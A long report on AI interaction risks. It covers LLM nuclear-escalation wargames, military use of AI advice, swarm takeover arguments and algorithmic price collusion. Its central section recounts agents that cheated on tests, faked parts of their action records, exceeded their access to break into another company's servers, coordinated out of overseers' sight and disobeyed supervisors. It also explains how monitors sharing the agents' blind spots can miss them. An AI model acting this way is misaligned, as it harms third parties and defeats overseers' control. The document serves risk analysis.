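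Repetition doesn't explain the whole gap. To produce nuclear use in 95% of games, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. The presence of an opponent, the rules or the choice of scenarios must have made Payne's models much more willing to use nuclear weapons than the single questions did.

Opponents' behavior probably affected escalation. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level moves, including threats, and found that the other side de-escalated on its next turn only a quarter of the time. The ladder had eight concessions, from a small one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

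Tactical nuclear weapons are for battlefield targets, while strategic ones threaten a rival's cities and homeland. In 76% of games at least one side threatened a strategic strike, but all-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps higher, to represent miscommunication or technical failure. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign against military targets in the other, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. So a model can cause all-out war without choosing it, if it escalates to within a few steps of it and an accident does the rest.

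### Deadlines

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. Opponents had learned that it usually held back, and some still predicted restraint on the turn when it struck.

Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The games with deadlines included scenarios in which a government was fighting for survival or feared a first strike, and these might have produced more escalation even without a time limit. A proper test would run each scenario with and without a deadline.

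The result still shows that testing a model in only one kind of scenario can mislead. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it too cautious, but real crises often have deadlines, such as an ultimatum or the approach of an enemy force.

### Comparison with human experts

High rates of escalation by AI models would matter less if people escalated as often. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The game had two moves and no nuclear option. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and killed or injured members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the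 same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

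Even when the experts' first move was de-escalatory, the probability of an aggressive second move was 65%, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 48 human teams.

The experts' main advantage may have been the quality of their disagreement. Simulated advisers made short statements and rarely contradicted one another, even when instructed to argue. Telling the models that every adviser was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the actions they chose. Kennedy's advisers changed their recommendation because some of them objected, and a leader would hear far fewer objections from simulated advisers that agree by default.

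### What the games reward

The most serious objection to these results concerns the game's rules. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and using nuclear weapons against conventional forces gained ground. A side won once its lead was large enough. Strikes destroyed some of both sides' forces, but a leader who launched a successful nuclear strike on the last turn could still be declared the winner. Since both players saw the results of earlier turns, they could learn that escalation was rewarded. No real leader would expect to win by those rules, so the 95% figure is a poor estimate of how often AI-advised states would use nuclear weapons.

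Rivera and colleagues' game had no rule that rewarded escalation with victory, so such a rule can't explain the escalation there, although the nations did have conflicting goals. In that respect, the game's smaller numbers are more informative. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from academic writing on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they end, but they did not test this idea.

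A second objection is that the models were acting out a drama. Payne's briefing describes one of the leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and novels about nuclear crises rarely end with a dull compromise. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4-Base justified one attack with "We have it! Let's use it", which sounds more like fiction than advice. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with identical briefings, and that each kept its own style whichever country it led. This shows that the briefing didn't dictate the outcome, but the models could still have been acting out a drama, each in its own way.

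Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the simulated players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, and the results did not change noticeably. The objection that models are just acting out a role also has less force when they give advice. A military planner who asks a model for options gives it a situation, a role and a set of aims, much as these researchers did. If that is enough to make a model act out a role, it may do so for the planner too.

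A third influence is the list of actions the models can choose from. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "none of the above" added as an option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, mostly mixtures such as talks backed by pressure, and only one had a nuclear element. Fixed lists leave out much of what diplomats do, including consulting allies and asking for more information, so these lists probably make models look more forceful than they would be in open conversation.

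In the same benchmark, sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear threats or use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT. The state's identity mattered more than this wording. When the models advised North Korea, 31% of their answers were nuclear threats or use, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the states' real policies. In the sample with the extra option, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

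### Whether users can fix the problem

If wording can increase escalation, it should also be able to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in a partial copy of Rivera and colleagues' game. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Its average escalation score was 6.37. Asking each nation to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut it by 48%.

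The second change also eliminated nuclear attacks. Without it, the model made about six across ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since anyone can make these changes at no cost.

Their experiment is good evidence that careless set-ups exaggerate the danger, but weaker evidence that careful ones remove it. Even with the de-escalation prompt, the score rose over the 14 days, reaching 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the prompt. They also tested only one model. Lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but not better. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

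A larger problem is that all eight nations got the same treatment. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game can't show whether nations achieved their aims, so it also can't show how much restraint disadvantages a nation whose rival has none. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back and lost every game to other models, which suggests that the disadvantage can be large. A government that saw such results might remove the de-escalation prompt from its own system, and its rivals would have the same reason to remove theirs. Keeping the prompts in place would then require an agreement between states, which is harder to arrange than a new prompt.

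### Whether leaders would follow the advice

The most common reply to these simulations is that people, not models, decide whether to go to war. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A famous case from September 1983 supports this reply. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a false alarm.

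But people often trust machines more than they should. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that occasionally made mistakes. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two-thirds followed it, although other instruments showed it was wrong.

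Soldiers under pressure have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwait-Iraq border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A senior official who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied its failures may be in the middle group.

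None of these studies tested heads of state in a nuclear crisis, and leaders have more advisers and more reason for doubt than students in a laboratory. Petrov's case also shows that independent judgement requires something to compare with the machine's report, which for him was his own idea of what an attack would look like.

An AI system can also influence a leader who doesn't defer to it. If the system drafts the three options that reach a president's desk, the president may choose freely among them without ever seeing an option it left out. This seems more likely than blind obedience, and it is harder to detect afterwards.

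Inconsistent advice would also be hard to notice, because an officer who asked once could not know that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs of the same question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, some runs recommended nuclear threats or use and others did not.

### What militaries use

Drinkall lists the US defence projects up to July 2025 that involved, or probably involved, language models. Scale AI adapted a Meta model into Defense Llama, which suggests courses of action and analyses adversaries. Anthropic's Claude has run on classified networks since late 2024 and summarises intelligence. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build agents for tasks including planning and intelligence work. OpenAI, Google and Meta have removed bans on military use from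 their policies.

The project closest to the simulations is Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, led by Scale AI with Microsoft and Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. It is meant to draft operational plans and orders and to run automated wargames that compare courses of action. The first users were to be the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, where a crisis with China or Russia would probably start. People review its output, but if models tend to escalate when they play both sides of a wargame, the plans that officers read from a tool like this could also favor escalation.

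Use has broadened since then. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. According to Payne, militaries were using AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support by February 2026. Britain has tried language models for training and for combining intelligence, and China has made AI in military planning a national priority.

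Contracts show what a military has bought but give little evidence of how much its commanders rely on it. Militaries mostly keep secret whether AI advice has influenced their decisions in a crisis. The argument that AI advice matters now is therefore based on the direction of spending and the speed of adoption, not on any known incident.

Drinkall also tested how models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 simulated conflicts, and all three sometimes attacked civilian objects. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of civilian deaths as a conflict went on, and a measure of expected casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. An officer who approved the first few recommendations might not notice such a gradual change.

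### Human control of nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made the commitment jointly, the first time the United States and China had done so.

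These commitments help guard against the worst version of the flash war, in which software launches missiles by itself, but they do much less to limit AI advice. A president who reads an AI-written assessment, chooses from AI-drafted options and gives the order in person has kept these commitments. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further than most by promising human involvement in the actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Even this wording allows AI advice, as long as a person takes part.

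The commitments are also hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with verification under a 1987 treaty, when inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They did so by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

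The line between nuclear and conventional systems is becoming less clear. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US plan to connect the data networks of all its forces and use AI to help commanders interpret the data. The plan includes integrating nuclear command and control. If an AI system misread a conventional attack on that shared network, the mistake could also appear in the information used for nuclear decisions.

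Human approval also works only if the system obeys when a person says no. Fujimoto and Benz summarise experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) on 12 models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Such disobedience matters only where a system can act on its own recommendations, and the seven states say they will not give AI that authority.

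### Where this leaves developers

Nuclear war would meet OpenAI's requirements for severity and irreversibility, but it might not meet the "net new" criterion, since states could have fought one at any time since the 1950s. AI advice could make a war more likely without making it larger, and the criterion does not clearly cover changes in probability. California's SB 53 gives developers another reason to leave the subject to governments, because it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

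The measurability criterion is easier to meet here than for most interaction risks. Few states have nuclear weapons, and they would probably use models from even fewer companies. A developer could therefore test its model against its main competitors' models in simulated crises, with and without deadlines. Payne did roughly this in 21 games, and his code is public.

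## Groups of agents that act together outside their instructions

In the failures described so far, automated systems mostly did the jobs people had given them, and the harm came from how those jobs interacted. Agents can also cooperate in ways that nobody asked for and that their developer would forbid. In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents did so and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Two detailed investigations followed, so there is better evidence for this route to harm than for most. How much more harm such a group could cause is disputed.

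### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to see their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. The other was a research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on one task, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

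METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days, along with one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, found a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

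At first the agents mostly asked one another for help. Later they shared tools and ways to cheat on the test, and gave one another assignments. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little budget left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results but give the group useful information.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. They had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating, but expected the scorer to read their records and reject those answers. According to METR, the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the answers would have passed. About 700 agents took part in the attack because of this false belief, which spread among them much as the invented contact list did in the AI Village.

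According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one server to having administrative control across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account, and they opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code that never took effect.

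Activity dropped on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once. METR doesn't know why they ended. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the remaining access, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert about agents inside its own systems.

METR's account has limits. Its researchers used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could investigate. It could also remove non-public details, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. METR's remit did not include how badly the agents had compromised Hugging Face, so the figures on that come from OpenAI.

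### How far it was from a catastrophe

The attack fell far short of both severity thresholds. OpenAI's report describes copied data, stolen credentials and a long clean-up, but no deaths or physical damage. No published estimate puts the cost near the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. Four things kept the harm small, and several of them would have had to be different for the attack to cause a catastrophe.

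| | July 2026 | What a catastrophe would probably have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A company that stores AI models and data | A system whose failure kills people or stops much of the economy |
| Goal | A passing score on a test | A goal that damage or lasting control would serve |
| Duration | About two days inside Hugging Face | Long enough to spread widely or outlast repairs |
| Detection | The victim noticed within days | Defenders who noticed late, or could not respond |

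Of the factors that limited the harm, the target may have been the closest to being different. Many other companies download models and software through Hugging Face, so if the agents had planted harmful code in a popular download, they could have reached far more computers than they broke into. The faulty CrowdStrike update, which cost an estimated $5.4 billion, gives a rough idea of the possible damage. That cost is above SB 53's threshold, but it would take about 37 such events to reach the low end of OpenAI's.

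Deaths on the scale in OpenAI's framework would require something more like a long grid outage in winter, and agents pursuing a test score have no reason to cause one. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It had mapped what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously.

However, the agents' modest goal protects people less than this suggests, because their methods grew more extreme while the goal stayed the same. They began by swapping hints and were attacking another company three days later. METR found that they knew the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Agents with an equally modest goal could do serious harm if achieving it meant attacking a system that runs a hospital.

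Luck also helped to limit the duration. Every agent that METR identified as a central coordinator had stopped by the morning of 12 July, for reasons unrelated to any defence that METR could identify. OpenAI says agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May. Staff who looked into an alert on 27 June saw that agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day.

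### Why a larger group might behave worse

Will Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that people underestimate this kind of danger. Anderson works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the survey by Hammond and colleagues. His first argument is about correlated misbehaviour. Hundreds of the July agents misbehaved in the same way in one particular situation, though they were not secretly pursuing one bad goal everywhere, as models do in much writing on AI takeover. A developer could therefore show that its model has no hidden long-term plan and still face thousands of copies suddenly misbehaving.

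Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Agents could pass a bad idea to one another, as they did in July, or many agents could encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as the single code base where most of an AI company's agents work. The second way requires no communication between agents. It is the shared-cause case described earlier, with misconduct as the failure.

The July figures give this argument mixed support. When the attack on Hugging Face began to spread, 533 agents had already been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. But if the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI launched means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board. As Anderson acknowledges, those were mostly agents that had already looked for a way to cheat. The incident is good evidence that agents already inclined to break the rules will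 do it together, but much weaker evidence that the group can corrupt agents that were behaving well.

Anderson's second argument is that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. It has three parts:

1. Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others.
2. Drift: if agents inside a group sometimes pick up new goals, the more ambitious ones give them more reason to win others over, and so spread further.
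3. Selection: when a developer shuts groups down, those that survive will be the more persistent and better hidden.

He credits the core of this to a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect risk of takeover by agent swarms. In a takeover, AI systems gain control that people can't win back, which could exceed every severity threshold. The risk is indirect because no single model has to want control at the start. That wish can arise as the group grows, because control is useful for almost any goal.

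The July attack supports formation only in part. Agents looked for others when they got stuck, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. The return of the message board after OpenAI took the first one down gives some support for selection. OpenAI also says that the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to look for one. There is no evidence of drift. The agents had the same goal on 13 July as on 8 July, a passing score, though five days is a short time to look for drift.

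The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes a forecast of how a takeover could begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, draw later and more capable models into it, and weaken the monitoring that might expose them. According to the forecast, frontier agents will be able to start such an operation within six months. An incident in OpenAI's report resembles the step of drawing in later models. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. They found it by accident while working on a test, and nothing suggests that the earlier agents had left it for a successor.

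The remaining steps are conjecture. A hidden operation would need to use computing power without anyone noticing, and keep running through software updates and the retirement of the models that started it. It would also have to turn access to computers into power over people, and the forecast as quoted doesn't explain how. The argument justifies testing for the first steps, but it is too weak to support a probability for the last.

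### What groups can do that single agents cannot

A swarm is a distinct danger only if it can do more than the same number of agents working separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of this in which agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the test, 45 cooperating agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 and used 6.5 million.

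The swarm found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about 3. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core code of each project, and roughly half of the swarm's finds were elsewhere. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The separate agents also found nine flaws that the swarm missed. On this evidence, cooperation in July may have added less than the number of agents did.

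Anthropic nonetheless predicts that specialised, coordinated groups will come to outperform separate agents, and Anderson thinks real attacks already benefit more from coordination than this test did. One of his reasons is that coordinated agents can finish an attack sooner. An attack that takes 700 hours of agent work would take one agent 29 days, and 700 agents could finish it in an hour if they divided the work perfectly. Either way, the attack would use the same number of tokens, but with 700 agents the defenders would have an hour to respond instead of a month. KQED reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

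METR also found that the group achieved things a single agent probably could not have. Agents sacrificed their own tasks to learn how the scorer behaved, which a lone agent could do only once. But METR says that the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and that it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Other experiments by Anthropic show how groups break up. In one, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The agents locked one another out and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. A rogue group whose members had conflicting tasks might break up in the same way, and METR saw some conflicts on the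 July message board.

This limit seems to be weakening. In the same experiment, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours. The older models produced piles of conflicting code that nobody combined. Later ones avoided conflict by hardly touching one another's files, and only the newest in that test, Sonnet 5, both shared files and merged its work. The games were poor in every case, but the trend is towards agents that can work together for longer. That is what their developers want, and it would help a rogue group too. (In many of the truces, the agents also asked a person to step in, which a rogue group would not do.)

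Agents can act alike without cooperating. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the same project at once, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another test, agents sharing a limited system flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

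Separating the agents may not stop them from cooperating either. In a simulated market, three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Attacking a company takes much more detailed planning than coordinating prices, so closing the message board would probably have badly hampered the July agents, though it would not have changed their willingness to cheat.

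### Whether monitoring would stop a larger attack

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report covers misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations, the kind Anderson worries about. The company accepts that this could happen but expects to catch it before it does catastrophic harm, at least where the harm is reversible. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably misbehave many times, that some of those attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that it would need to notice only one.

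This argument can be very strong for a large group. If a monitoring system had only a 1% chance of catching each agent, and the chances were independent, it would miss all 700 less than once in a thousand times (0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009), so correlated misbehaviour would make agents easier to catch. But the monitor is usually an AI model too, and if it shares the agents' blind spot, it will miss all of them, however many there are. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family. He calls Anthropic's report generally thoughtful and its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates very widespread correlated failures.

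Noticing strange behaviour is also not enough. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack but did not prevent it. When hundreds of agents are doing strange but mostly harmless things, the hard part is recognising which behaviour matters.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and tested it on a simulation of the July incident. As The Tribune reported on 30 October, the company says the new system would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment. The alert would have come more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents in time.

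The company ran this test itself, on an incident it had studied for months before it finished building the system. Knowing what the July agents did makes it easier to build something that catches them. A replay also can't show how many false alarms the system would raise in ordinary work, or whether staff would act on a real one. The warning time is still impressive, since even a response that took a full day would have come before the breach.

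A real incident from September is better evidence. When a model got onto the internet from an environment that OpenAI meant to keep isolated, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The incident involved one model escaping, not a group trying to hide.

The July agents tried to hide some of what they did. METR found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. The agents meant to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they meant to fool people. But the same technique would mislead any monitor that relied on those records. OpenAI's new system also examines patterns inside the model, which this kind of forgery does not alter.

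OpenAI monitors its own training, tests and internal use, along with some outside deployments. Each developer would see only part of a group that included several companies' agents or ran on a model that anyone can download. In August, according to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. During testing, they had also pressed the volunteer who maintained a piece of software to accept malicious code. These agents were all Anthropic's, but any developer's agents can read a public repository.

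### What the frameworks already cover

Most of what happened in July falls under risks that OpenAI already tracks. Cyberattack is one of its three tracked capabilities. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached the "critical" cyber level of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on that point. Its categories for loss of control and undermining safeguards also apply. In its April risk report, Anthropic had examined what limits the spread of this kind of misbehaviour.

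So the frameworks do not ignore rogue groups. An attack by such a group also meets OpenAI's criteria more easily than a market crash does. Hackers broke into companies long before 2021, but only a large organisation could field 700 of them at once, and it would have had to decide to do so. An attack of that size that nobody ordered is much easier to classify as net new.

The frameworks lack a way to assess a group of agents. A test of one copy, or of one deliberately organised team, can miss what a group achieves by sharing discoveries. It also can't show whether agents will look for one another, or how many will join in once one of them breaks the rules. Anderson notes that very few of the safety tests developers have published involve several agents.

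Safeguards have the same gap. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate copies of Claude. Each task passed the checks, and Anthropic's monitoring at first did not detect the campaign. People directed that campaign, but agents that divided work among themselves would create the same problem.

Hammond and colleagues had already warned of such groups, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had called for a new research field on threats that arise when agents interact. The missing tests would be easier to build than tests for markets or power grids. The agents involved in July all belonged to OpenAI and ran on its computers, so the company could deliberately repeat the experiment in a sealed system. It could give many copies of an agent impossible tasks and a way to communicate, then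 count how many cheat, how many join in and how many report the others to a person. Testing groups that include other companies' agents would require those companies to test together.

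## Harm that accumulates slowly and may not be reversible

The victim of the attack on Hugging Face noticed it, and the attack ended within days. Agents could also harm almost everyone a little at a time, with no incident to investigate. One such harm occurs when pricing software learns to keep prices high. Economists have studied it closely enough to check whether the losses stay small and whether people can undo them.

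### Prices that rise without an agreement

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in the *American Economic Review* that simple programs can learn to collude on their own. Two programs sold rival products in a simulated market. In each round, both programs saw the previous round's prices and chose one of 15 prices. Over time, each came to prefer the choices that had earned it the most. Each product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.92.

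The programs settled on prices that gave them 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. When both charged the same price, it was between 1.70 and 1.80, or 15% to 22% above the competitive level. They sustained these prices by retaliating against price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. The share of extra profit fell to about 64% with three sellers and about 56% with four.

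The programs needed about 850,000 rounds to learn this, which was a good reason to doubt that it would happen in real shops. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market, and prices were well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The agents received one of two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One warned them against strategies that would undermine profits, and the other reminded them that undercutting a rival sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, and higher with the first.

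German petrol stations are closer to a field test, because many adopted pricing software from 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated that adopters' margins rose by 9% on average. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from changes in how they set prices. If the margin was 8 cents on a litre costing €1.40, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents, which few drivers would notice.

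Small overcharges can add up to large losses. US consumers spend about $21 trillion a year. Suppose agents set prices for 5% of that, about $1 trillion, and keep them 1% too high. Buyers would then overpay by about $10 billion a year, or about $1.50 a week for the average household. The yearly total is ten times the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, although that threshold applies to single incidents and this loss would not come from one. It would take 20 years for the losses to reach $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's threshold.

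Most of that $10 billion moves from buyers to sellers. Output is lost only when people buy less because of the higher price, and economists approximate that loss as ½ × (how strongly demand responds to price) × (price rise)² × spending. If a 1% price rise cuts demand by 1%, the loss is about $50 million a year. So the overcharge costs consumers a lot but does little damage to the economy.

People can also reverse this kind of harm. Many US landlords set rents with software from RealPage that drew on their competitors' private data. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, and in November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement that would restrict the use of such data. Landlords also agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million, which is under 4% of one year's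 estimated overcharge. Competition law is better at stopping this harm than at compensating the people harmed. It may also fail to cover programs that separately learn to match each other's prices, because US law bans agreements to fix prices and these programs may never make such an agreement.

The harm here can be corrected because courts, legislators and competing sellers still work. According to three arguments about slow catastrophe, AI could weaken them too.

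### Production that nobody steers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Its argument has five steps:

1. Companies that let AI systems run their management outcompete companies that wait for people to decide.
2. Automated companies deal faster with one another, so they form a network that supplies its own materials, machines and software.
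3. The network sells people cheap goods, so courts find no harm to consumers, and countries that regulate it strictly fall behind.
4. People come to depend on the network, and governments can't shut it down without fighting both the companies and the people who need them.
5. The network keeps expanding until it uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

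Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version AI replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate themselves to avoid losing the companies' business. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Correcting one company's AI system would therefore not be enough to prevent this ending, since a competitor would take the company's place.

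The fifth step is the hardest to believe, because it is unclear why an AI system that serves a company's shareholders would use up their drinking water. Critics raised this with Critch, adding that a company could spend a little on keeping people alive and still compete just as hard. He replied that each board would tell its AI manager to stop checking in, because the checks slow the company down. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the checks, he argued, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. He accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored the cost would win early on.

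Given his reply, the argument depends mainly on the third step. Governments exist partly to enforce bargains that competitors can't make for themselves, such as safety rules and fishing quotas. The story holds only if governments fail at this everywhere that matters.

### Small disruptions that wear down society

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. On the decisive hypothesis, a sudden large event does it, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. The reasoning runs as follows:

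1. Many AI systems each cause limited harm, for example through manipulation, surveillance, security breaches or job losses.
2. These harms spread between the economy, politics and the military, and make one another worse.
3. Each harm leaves society less able to repair the next.
4. A weakened society can collapse after a shock that a healthy one would have absorbed.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, the trigger is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what is happening, and regional wars grow. The blackouts and crashes described earlier ended because help came from outside the failing system, for example from a central bank, a neighbouring grid or buyers with cash. She argues that AI could gradually weaken all of these sources of help at once.

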